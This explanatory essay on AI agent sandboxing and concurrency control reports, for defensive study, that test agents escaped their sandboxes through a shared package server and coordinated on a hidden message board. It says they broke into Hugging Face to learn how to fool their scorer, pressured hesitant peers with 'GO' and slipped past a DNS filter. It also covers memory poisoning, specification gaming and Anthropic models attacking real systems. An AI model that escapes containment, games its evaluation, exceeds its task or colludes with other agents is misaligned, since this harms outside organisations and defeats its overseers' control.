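An agent that saves a malicious instruction in its notes may follow it in a later session. Anthropic says an agent can also reload such an instruction at each startup from the product's memory, project instruction files, shared workspaces or the saved state of scheduled agents.

OpenClaw-type agents keep their memories in text files. Pirch and colleagues warn that when such an agent compacts a long conversation, an error or a malicious instruction can end up in these files and influence the agent's later behaviour. After the trouble with Yue's inbox, her agent added a rule to its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval before any bulk email operation. The file survives compaction, so the agent is less likely to lose this rule than the original one. But the rule is only text, which the model may not follow, and an attacker's instruction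 in the same file would last just as long.

Configuration files can be more dangerous than memories because software may act on them without going through the model. One example is the Claude Code flaw that let a project's settings file run a command. Anthropic's fix makes Claude Code wait until the user trusts the project, but this would probably do little to protect a user whose agent changes the settings after that.

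Starting each session in a new virtual machine removes only what was stored in the old one. Anything Cowork's agent writes to folders mounted from the host remains after that machine is gone.

The best way to protect configuration is to make it read-only for the agent, which rarely needs to change its own rules. Memory is harder to protect because the agent has to write to it. Pirch and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from and cleaning memories before the agent stores them. The harness could then ignore notes based on web pages whenever the agent has access to a bank account. However, knowing where a memory came from doesn't establish whether it is true.

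Anthropic expects more agents to need a classifier that inspects their stored context at the start of a session. A classifier might catch an instruction to send out passwords, but it could miss a false note that a supplier has changed its bank account, because the note looks like an ordinary fact. A person reviewing the agent's memories would have the same difficulty unless they called the supplier. Erasing the memory after each task avoids the problem but also erases everything useful in it.

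### Wrong answers and bad goals

An agent in a flawless sandbox can still claim the wrong deduction on a tax return. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that language models often make up plausible answers when they lack the knowledge. Giving an agent a search tool doesn't fully solve this, because the agent may rely on what the model learned in training without making that clear. The agencies recommend confirming the important parts of an answer against several sources, which takes up some of the time the agent saved.

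An agent can also cause harm by meeting its stated goal in a way the operator didn't intend, which is called specification gaming. In the agencies' example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates because installing them requires a restart. The operator can prevent this by removing the agent's permission to change the update settings, but only if she thinks of it beforehand. The agencies suggest testing agents for such shortcuts and giving them explicit lists of things not to do, but neither measure can cover every shortcut.

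Bruce Schneier, who writes Schneier on Security, had used examples like the gym booking in his talks about "AI genies" before it happened. The comparison is good, since genies in stories grant wishes in ways the wisher regrets, but part of the problem was the wish itself. Andrew's request to book a class was innocuous, as Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says. His later request to move to the top of the waiting list was less so, because nobody can do that without pushing other people down. Engadget wonders how Andrew could have used his agent more responsibly when all he wanted was a gym class, but he could have kept his fourth place on the list.

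## What did the incidents of 2026 show about sandboxes?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection, but all the sandboxes could reach the same internal software package server. The agents used that server to contact one another and get onto the internet. Other incidents that year were simpler because the agents already had internet access.

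### The test environment

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit a security flaw in a program. An agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block this kind of work, which made the sandbox more important than usual.

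OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes two separate limits. Each run had its own container, with a shell, Python and other tools. Network controls outside the container determined what the run could contact. OpenAI wanted these controls to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and to let staff trace a connection to the model that made it.

The agents still had to install software packages. OpenAI didn't want containers to contact public package sites directly, so it ran a package proxy, a server that downloads packages and keeps copies for the containers to install. The proxy was Artifactory, made by JFrog. In its first public statement about the attack, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated, with network access limited to installing packages through this proxy.

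The containers couldn't reach the internet, but Artifactory could, because it had to download packages. An agent that got Artifactory to send a request the agent chose would therefore have internet access without defeating the firewall.

Many of OpenAI's research jobs also used the same Artifactory login. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. An agent could see which packages other agents were installing, and so discover that the others existed.

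### Warnings before July

The incidents began with tasks that the agents couldn't complete. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't open. It attacked Artifactory to try to reach them, but failed. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database file. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, so it saved a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

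Other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own. The shared login let them write files, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. By 26 May, information from the notes had helped agents find a flaw in Artifactory that gave them internet access.

OpenAI noticed signs of this activity several times:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team saw it, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't learn how significant it was |
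| 27 June | An agent scanning the internal network, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, which had crashed | Took the server offline, closed the known holes, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and investigated |

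The response to the 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse. Two weeks before the attack, the staff who investigated the alert had already worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. These were the two most important facts about the coming attack, yet the test continued.

OpenAI responded on 5 July, but it treated the problem as a compromised server. It rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the message board only as a side effect. The tests then resumed with the same sort of agents, some of the same impossible tasks and a new copy of the same server.

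### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were back on the internet by the early hours of 8 July, about a day after the tests restarted. They also set up a new message board. OpenAI had removed the shared login from new jobs, so this time the agents created folders in Artifactory and put their messages in the folder names.

On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, even though it already controlled the virtual machine. It got out instead by exploiting Artifactory, the one exception OpenAI had built into those controls.

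Between 10 and 13 July, agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

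METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so most never joined the board. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute.

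These counts could change somewhat. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that it disclosed any redactions that were important to its conclusions.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI's statement in July said the agents were trying to steal test solutions from Hugging Face. METR gives a different explanation. Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed the automated scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

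OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the attack did not improve their scores.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and a very large reasoning budget has plenty of time to examine its sandbox. Test designers should therefore consider what an agent will do when it gets stuck, as well as what it needs to succeed.

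### Detection and response

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorting through security alerts helped reveal the attack. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and published its account on 16 July. It found no evidence that the attacker had altered the public models or datasets.

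Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching an outside model provider.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. It didn't find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, when credentials in files the agents had saved matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI didn't know about the breach for about a week.

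The delay also had consequences inside OpenAI. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters and had read 956 secrets from a credential store. They had used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape an Artifactory container and take control of its host machine. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the server in early July without fixing this flaw, which was already weeks old.

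After the discovery, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely, cut off outbound network access from the research sandboxes and later removed Artifactory from that environment. It also required every workload there to run in a microVM. On 25 July, it stopped all use of the internal research model that had driven most of the attack.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI improved those monitors already knowing about this incident, so catching it is an easy test. The 27 June alert also shows that detection isn't enough.

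A new rule on responding to alerts may therefore do more good than the new monitors. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Previously, a run continued unless someone made the case for stopping it.

### The package server was part of the boundary

OpenAI's containers and firewall depended on Artifactory, a server that wasn't designed for containment. It handles many package formats, accepts plug-ins and has its own permission system, and an attacker could potentially exploit each of those features. Every agent could connect to the server, which had internet access, so a serious bug in it compromised every sandbox. Artifactory was therefore part of the trusted computing base.

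Anthropic had learned from Claude Cowork that permission to contact an address gives access to every function available there. OpenAI's case is worse because the agents also gained functions that the server offered only by mistake. The agents found new flaws in Artifactory within days of the early July repairs, so fixing each flaw after an agent finds it is a poor way to manage that risk. Artifactory is an established commercial product, which shows that a standard component isn't necessarily safer than a custom one when used for a job it wasn't designed for.

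A simpler arrangement would separate downloading from serving. One machine, which the agents can't contact, would download approved packages from the internet and copy them to a second machine, which the agents can read from but has no route to the internet. An agent that took over the second machine would gain only the packages on it. The drawback is that somebody has to predict which packages the agents will need, and an agent that lacks one gets stuck, which is how the trouble started in May.

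OpenAI's new design puts untrusted code in virtual machines and limits its network access at both the sandbox and the cluster. The second limit helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. If both allowed access to the same package server, one flaw in that server would let an agent past both. OpenAI says it is therefore isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

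### Separate sandboxes with a shared store

OpenAI intended the ExploitGym agents to work alone, and each had a separate container. But all the agents could write to Artifactory, which was outside the containers. METR notes that the folder trick required only the permissions an agent needs to install packages. In Lampson's terms, the message board was a storage channel, and it could carry more data than signals sent through processor load.

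Working together made the agents more dangerous. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

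If agents are really isolated, a company can estimate its total risk by testing one agent and multiplying by the number it runs. When agents share a store, one agent's discovery becomes available to all of them, so the chance of a disaster depends on the luckiest agent rather than the average one.

The store also remained after the agents that used it had stopped running. On 19 July, a different unreleased model found a stolen signing key in Artifactory's cache, along with code for using it, and regained administrator access without repeating the original attack.

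A company can give each run its own package cache and delete the cache with the container. It can also let agents read a shared cache but not write to it, even indirectly. If the cache saves whatever agents request, they can leave messages in it through their requests. Private caches use more storage and download the same packages repeatedly. That seems acceptable for an agent that looks for security flaws, but it might not be worthwhile for one that tidies spreadsheets.

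### Incidents at other companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told to complete a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a practice hack, but some of the systems they attacked were real.

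The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noticed the signs but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the system date was in 2026. The newest of the three, an unreleased model, stopped. Its restraint doesn't make the configuration any safer, because a sandbox should work whether or not the model correctly guesses that it is in one.

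Anthropic found the three incidents among more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. That rate is a poor guide to how the models behave when a sandbox is left open, because it isn't limited to runs that had internet access.

The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Two of the three organisations hadn't detected the intrusions either. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It has since added a test with a misconfigured exercise that has no legitimate solution.

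A fourth case involved no sandbox failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access. Google's case may be similar, since Green mentions in passing that the company coaxed Gemini into attacking some websites but doesn't describe an escape.

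OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when an agent in training used DNS, the name-lookup system, to reach a chatbot outside the sandbox. OpenAI had a filter on these lookups, but the agent got past it. The route was familiar, unlike the flaws in Artifactory. Green notes that OpenAI responded by pausing further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model.

| Incident | State of the isolation | How the agent reached outside systems |
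|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Present, but overcome | Unknown flaws in a permitted package server |
| Anthropic's three cases, from April | Misconfigured | An internet connection that Anthropic hadn't intended |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported in August | Absent by choice | An internet connection that the testers provided |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Present, but overcome | Name lookups that got past a filter |

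An agent broke through working isolation in only two of these four rows, both at OpenAI. This doesn't show that OpenAI's sandboxes were worse than Anthropic's, because the models in Anthropic's incidents already had an internet connection and so had no reason to break out. Those incidents didn't test how well Anthropic's sandbox would have resisted an agent that tried.

### Would better sandboxes have held?

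The chief executive of Coder, which sells environments for running agents, argues that properly built sandboxes would have contained the agents. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Anthropic's incidents support his claim. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and a tested network block would have prevented all three intrusions.

The Hugging Face attack partly supports him. OpenAI gave agents with very strong hacking skills a shared login to a complicated server, let them write to it and left a known Linux flaw unfixed. An experienced security engineer could have objected to each of these decisions without knowing anything about AI. But OpenAI and JFrog didn't know about the flaws that let the agents onto the internet until the agents used them, so OpenAI couldn't have fixed them in advance, though it could have limited the damage by giving the server less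 access.

The claim could also become true by definition. If "properly built" means that no agent can get out, then every escape proves that the sandbox was badly built, and the claim can't help anyone choose a sandbox. It is useful only if the design is specified before agents attack it.

OpenAI now requires virtual machines as sandboxes, but Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, is pessimistic about ordinary ones. He quotes a test in which the model GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out so often that the tester concluded an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills. The tester blamed the number of features that such a machine exposes, including its emulated display.

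According to a passage that a reader quotes under Schneier's post, the agent in the same test froze a machine running Firecracker, a stripped-down microVM system, but didn't escape. The tester said it might have escaped with more time. One trial isn't much evidence, but the result fits the explanation that a system with fewer features has fewer flaws to exploit.

The Hugging Face attack supports Schneier's side less than it might seem to. Two agents took over the virtual machine around their sandbox, but OpenAI doesn't report that any agent defeated a hypervisor to get from a virtual machine into the host. The escape on 19 July was from a container. The decisive failures were in a service on the network, and even a perfect virtual machine with access to that service would not have prevented them.

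One boundary did hold during the attack. An agent took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and attacked Hugging Face from there. The agent had full control inside the customer's container, but Modal told OpenAI that its platform and isolation weren't compromised. This is only mildly encouraging, because the agent could already reach Hugging Face from inside the container and may have had little reason to attack Modal itself.

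Green describes a problem that stronger sandboxes wouldn't solve. In a passage that Willison quotes, he says the notes that agents left in the package cache changed what the recipients did. He argues that if email, Slack or shared documents took the place of the cache, personal agents would have the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads by itself between machines. A malicious message could take over one agent, which would then send it to others.

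The messages from July show this kind of influence. One agent was preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it shouldn't because the company was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Even perfect virtual machines would not have prevented this influence if both agents could still read the same message board.

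Influence had limits even in July, since some agents read the board, called the attack unethical and declined to join. Green also says nobody has yet seen a self-spreading attack in the wild, although OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves. His argument is most convincing for agents whose job is to communicate. OpenAI could remove Artifactory from its research sandboxes, but a personal assistant without email or messages would be useless to many people who want one.

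The two sides of this dispute are partly answering different questions. Better configuration would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and less access would have made the Hugging Face attack much harder. Neither measure would stop one agent from persuading another through a channel both are supposed to use. Preventing that requires checking the messages or limiting what an agent can do after reading them.

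### What the reduced safeguards limit

The agents in the July attack ran on models with fewer refusals than the ones OpenAI's customers use, and without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use with safeguards, was also involved. Redwood Research, which worked on the investigation with METR, estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

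The production safeguards would probably have made a large difference. In a new test built after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. It also found that auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and it calls some of them preliminary.

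So a company can't use the incident to estimate how often an ordinary coding agent will attack its network. But even if safeguards cut the rate of attacks 100-fold, there might still be a problem at this scale. If one run in ten would have attacked outside systems without safeguards, one in a thousand still would with them, or about ten in 10,000 runs.

The missing safeguards matter much less for judging the sandbox itself, because a sandbox is supposed to contain the model whatever it does. An attacker can run an open-weight model without OpenAI's safeguards. Safeguards might have kept the agents from looking for the flaws in Artifactory, but they wouldn't have made the server any harder to exploit.

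## How does sandboxing differ from concurrency control?

In the July attack, agents that OpenAI meant to work alone used a shared server to work together. Many other agents share a code repository or database because their users want them to, and they can ruin each other's work without attacking anything. Concurrency control prevents this with rules that order or repair simultaneous reads and writes so that the combined result is correct.

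Sandboxing and concurrency control both aim for "isolation", but of different kinds. Sandboxing provides confinement, which limits what an agent can reach, while concurrency control provides transactional isolation, which keeps simultaneous tasks from interfering with each other. Confinement matters even when only one agent is running. Tasks need transactional isolation only if they share data or other resources, but in that case they need it even if every agent is trustworthy and makes no mistakes.

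### Stale reads and lost updates

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two ways agents can conflict over a shared file called `utils.py`.

In the first, agent A reads the file, finds a function named `f_A` and starts writing a program that uses it. While A's model is still generating the code, agent B renames the function to `func_A`. A then saves its program with the old name, and the program breaks. This is a stale read, which means an agent acts on something that has changed since the agent read it.

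In the second, A speeds up one function in `utils.py` while B fixes a bug in another. Both start from the same version, and each saves the whole file when it finishes. If B saves last, its version replaces A's, and A's improvement disappears without an error message, which is called a lost update. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

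Both failures would disappear if the agents ran one at a time. That is slow, though, so databases usually aim for serializability, which lets tasks overlap as long as the outcome matches that of running them one at a time in some order. Two agents have two possible orders, A then B or B then A. With n agents there are n! orders, and the outcome has to match only one of them.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, require that each agent see what it would have seen at its place in the serial order, and that everything the agents share end up as that order would have left it. The lost update fails this test because running the agents in either order would leave both changes in `utils.py`, while the actual file contains only one.

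Serializability doesn't guarantee that an agent's work is correct. If B's bug fix is wrong, every order leaves the wrong fix in the file. It also allows any order, so if two agents try to book the last seat on a flight, either may get it.

### A bad image copied before its repair

Lyu and colleagues measured a less obvious collision on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in containers across a group of machines. A Kubernetes deployment specifies which program to run and how many copies. Kubernetes runs the program from an image, which is a package of the program's files.

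Agents A and B worked on the same cluster at the same time. A faulty update had put the wrong image on an unknown number of deployments, and A had to find and repair them all. B had to prepare a canary release, a trial version that receives a small share of live traffic, for a service called geo. B was told to give the canary the same image as geo.

| Time | What happened | What the agent now believed |
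|---|---|---|
| Start | A listed the deployments and found the wrong image on geo and two others | A: there are three deployments to repair |
| 4.5 seconds | B read geo's image, which was still the wrong one | B: this is the image to copy |
| 6.1 seconds | B created the canary with the wrong image | A still had only three deployments on its list |
| 8.2 seconds | A repaired the three deployments | B still believed that geo used the old image |

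Both agents reported success, but the canary deployment still had the wrong image. It was set to run zero copies, so the error would cause no trouble until the next release sent live traffic to the canary.

No serial order produces this result. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image into the canary. If B had gone first, A would have found the canary in its search and repaired it as a fourth deployment.

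Database theory has a way to detect this without running both orders. B read geo's image before A changed it, so B must come before A in any equivalent serial order. But A listed the deployments before B created the canary, so A must also come before B. Drawn as arrows between A and B, these requirements form a cycle. Any run without a cycle is serializable, and while some runs with a cycle still happen to match a serial order, this one didn't.

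Neither agent exceeded its permissions. A was supposed to list and repair deployments, and B was supposed to read geo's image and create a canary. They didn't write to the same deployments, so letting each agent change only its own deployments would have made no difference. Putting each agent in its own virtual machine wouldn't have helped either, because both would still have needed access to the cluster.

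A sandbox generally decides whether to allow an action when the agent attempts it. B's read at 4.5 seconds was a problem only because of what A did at 8.2 seconds, and the same read at ten seconds would have been fine. A permission to read geo's image applies equally to both reads.

Lyu and colleagues' claim that no stronger model would have acted differently seems too strong, because A's final check listed the new canary and A decided it was outside the incident. A more careful model might have compared the canary's image with the correct one. But that would have worked only because A happened to check again after B created the canary.

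### Four combinations

An agent system can have sandboxing without concurrency control, or concurrency control without sandboxing. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler. Each agent worked in its own container without internet access and sent its changes to a shared repository. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another.

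This worked while there were many separate tasks. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively a single task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Their containers didn't prevent this, because each agent was supposed to change the repository. Carlini solved the problem by having an established compiler build most of the kernel's files, so each agent worked on different files and found different bugs.

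Conversely, an agent can satisfy concurrency control and still leak private data. An agent working alone is always serializable, since there is only one order to match. The agent in Anthropic's phishing test worked alone and still sent out the user's cloud credentials.

| | Weak or no concurrency control | Good concurrency control |
|---|---|---|
| Not confined | Two agents on a laptop edit the same file and lose one of the fixes, and a malicious README gets one of them to upload the user's cloud keys | An agent working alone follows a phishing prompt and sends out cloud credentials |
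| Confined | Carlini's agents, each in its own container, overwrite each other's changes | Agents avoid both kinds of failure but can still do bad work within their permissions |

The two protections also differ in what their designers have to worry about:

| | Sandboxing | Concurrency control |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assumed | A careless, misbehaving or compromised agent | Bad timing between agents that may all be acting correctly |
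| Property guaranteed | The agent can't go beyond its permitted files, destinations and credentials | The result matches some one-at-a-time order |
| Where it is enforced | In a kernel, hypervisor or proxy that the agent doesn't control | In the shared database or file store, or in software through which all the agents reach it |
| Sign of failure | An agent reaches something it shouldn't | Permitted actions combine into a wrong result |
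| Remedy | Fix the boundary, narrow the access and replace exposed credentials | Delay, repeat or repair the conflicting work |

Sandbox violations and concurrency failures have to be investigated differently. If an agent connects to a forbidden address, one line in a network log can prove it. In the Kubernetes case, every line in the log would look fine, so an investigator would have to know what each agent had read and when. Many systems record reads less carefully than changes.

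The difference in assumed threats matters even more. A designer who assumes that agents cooperate can ask them to follow a protocol, such as checking a file before editing it, but a sandbox designer can't rely on this because an agent influenced by an attacker may ignore the request.

### Locks

Locking is the oldest way to get serializability. Before an agent reads something, it takes a shared lock, which lets other agents read it but not change it. Before an agent changes something, it takes an exclusive lock, which stops other agents from reading or changing it. In the version that Lyu and colleagues tested, agents hold their locks until they finish the whole task.

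Locks can produce a deadlock, in which each agent waits for the other. This happened when Lyu and colleagues repeated the Kubernetes case with locking. A had locked the list of deployments by reading it, so B couldn't add the canary. B had locked geo by reading its image, so A couldn't repair it. The system broke the deadlock by restarting B.

A database transaction may hold its locks for a few milliseconds, but an agent holds them while its model generates text, which can take minutes. Agents also tend to read widely before they start, for instance by searching an entire repository, so they lock many things they will never change.

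In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a system at Cursor, which makes a coding editor, where agents claimed tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Twenty agents completed about as much work as two or three would have, because most of them were waiting for the lock. Some failed to release the lock, and some changed the file without taking it.

If an agent can change a file without holding the lock, the lock is only an instruction to wait, like a prompt telling the agent not to write outside a folder. Cursor reports in a follow-up that more prompting didn't solve the problem. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2026) concludes that a deterministic component outside the model has to provide the guarantee. Sandbox designers reached the same conclusion about file and network limits.

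### Optimistic validation

The main alternative is optimistic concurrency control. Agents work without locks, and the system checks at the end whether anything an agent read has changed. If nothing has, it accepts the agent's changes. Otherwise it discards them and the agent tries again.

Retrying after a conflict wastes little work if conflicts are rare, but conflicts become more likely the longer an agent takes. Suppose other agents change something it has read λ times a minute on average, at random moments, and the agent needs T minutes from its first read to its final save. The chance that nothing changes in that time is e^(−λT), so the agent needs an average of e^(λT) attempts.

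With one relevant change a minute, a ten-millisecond database transaction almost always succeeds the first time. A one-minute agent task needs about 2.7 attempts on average, and a three-minute task needs about 20. These numbers are invented and probably too pessimistic, because real agents eventually finish and stop making changes. Still, they show why a method that suits databases can waste much of an agent's work.

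Cursor replaced its locks with optimistic concurrency control. Lin found this simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor got better results by dividing the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which complete them without coordinating with each other.

The final check can also miss changes. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes software that records which shared documents each agent fetches and checks them for changes before accepting the agent's work. In one example, two agents write a database migration and some tests after reading that the project uses PostgreSQL. A third agent then changes the shared description of the database to SQLite. The first two agents write only their own documents, but both documents now describe the wrong database. The software would reject both and make the two agents read the new description.

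In one experiment, 590 of 639 accepted changes were based on diverging views of the shared documents when the check was off, compared with 0 of 638 when it was on. But S-Bus doesn't record everything an agent relies on. On its main workload, the record of what an agent fetched in a single step covered only 26.1% of the material the agent used in that step. Including everything fetched earlier in the session raises coverage, but Khan still puts the true figure below 70%.

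The 590 changes weren't necessarily bad. In another of Khan's experiments, each agent wrote its own document, and the results were fully coherent whether the agents had read fresh or stale material. A check that rejects every stale read therefore discards some good work.

S-Bus even made contradictions slightly more common when all the agents wrote to the same document. With the check on, every document contained contradictions, compared with 85.6% when later changes replaced earlier ones. S-Bus had preserved every agent's contributions, including conflicting ones.

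A database can't check facts it doesn't store. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a supplier's certificate, the spending rules and a manager's approval before it places an order. If the issuer revokes the certificate while the agent is reasoning, the database may still accept the order, because nothing in the database has changed. The order is serializable even though the reason for placing it no longer holds.

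### Telling the agent what changed

Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent system notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent then uses its model to decide whether the change matters and which parts of its work to redo, an ability that ordinary database transactions lack.

Notifications alone can cause an endless loop. Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent has to set x to half of y, and the other has to set y to half of x. If each agent recalculates whenever it is notified of a change, each correction triggers another, and the numbers keep shrinking.

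CoAgent avoids this by ranking the agents before they start and sending notifications only from higher-ranked agents to lower-ranked ones. Suppose the first agent ranks higher and sets x to 4. The second agent, which read x when it was still 8, sets y to 4. It is then notified that x is now 4, changes y to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if the agents had run in order of rank.

A lower-ranked agent may also change something before a higher-ranked agent does. CoAgent then undoes the early change and applies both changes in the right order. An action that it can't undo, such as a payment, has to wait until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

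In the Kubernetes case, CoAgent notified B that geo's image had changed. B worked out that only the canary's image was affected and replaced it with one command, finishing 6.4 seconds after A repaired geo. Under optimistic concurrency control, B had to discard about 32 seconds of work and start again.

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on this case and nine others:

| Method | Kubernetes case | Average speed over ten workloads | Average tokens |
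|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 seconds, correct | 1× | 1× |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds, wrong | About 1.5× | About 1× |
| Locking | 53.1 seconds, correct | 1.04× | Not given |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 seconds, correct | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds, correct | 1.4× | 1.15× |

Agents without coordination got the right result in only 13% of trials. Locking and optimistic concurrency control raised that rate sharply but gave up nearly all the benefit of running agents together. Locking led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and optimistic control led to 0.95 restarts. CoAgent's success rate was about five percentage points lower than that of running one agent at a time.

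The results are a good comparison of how the methods handle conflicts, but the 13% doesn't measure how often agents collide in practice. The original tasks were independent of one another, so the researchers wrote a second task for each that was designed to conflict with it. Each workload had two agents and ten trials, and all the agents used the same inexpensive model.

Khan's *Verified Detection* found lower costs for optimistic control. One version used about 8% more tokens on one workload and had no clear added cost on the others, while locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with one model and 2.3 times with another. The difference from CoAgent's results may come partly from the workloads. Khan's agents protected individual steps of reading, generating and writing, so a conflict wasted less work than restarting a whole task would.

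### What CoAgent assumes

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's result matches a serial order, but the proof depends on three assumptions:

- Each agent would succeed if it ran alone from a suitable starting point.
- Agents use only tools that declare what they read and change, and they take in each notification before acting again.
- An agent that receives a notification correctly judges what the change affects and repairs its own work.

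The last assumption is the least certain, because it depends on the model's judgement. In five of 100 trials, the agent received the notification but misjudged whether it was relevant. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be about 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, which seems likely, but they tested only one model on these workloads.

The requirement for declared tools rules out an ordinary shell, because nobody can reliably list everything an arbitrary command will read or change. CoAgent therefore has a second agent that writes tools on request. It built 25 tools for 71 cluster-management tasks. Agents using these tools completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents with a plain shell. The researchers attribute this gain, which had little to do with concurrency, to the agents getting ideas of what to check from the list of tools.

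These assumptions also show why CoAgent can't replace a sandbox. CoAgent can limit an agent to declared tools, but it can't force the agent to repair its work honestly. An agent following a malicious prompt could read the notification about geo's image and leave the canary unchanged. It could also use a declared tool to send private data to an approved address, and the result would still match a serial order.

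### Are most coordination failures concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures usually blamed on poor communication or coordination between agents are concurrency failures. Suppose one agent announces a plan, a second corrects it, and a third starts work before the correction arrives. The third agent has acted on a stale read, although the failure might look like bad communication. If Yang and colleagues are right, developers should spend less effort getting agents to discuss their work and more on controlling how agents read and change shared state.

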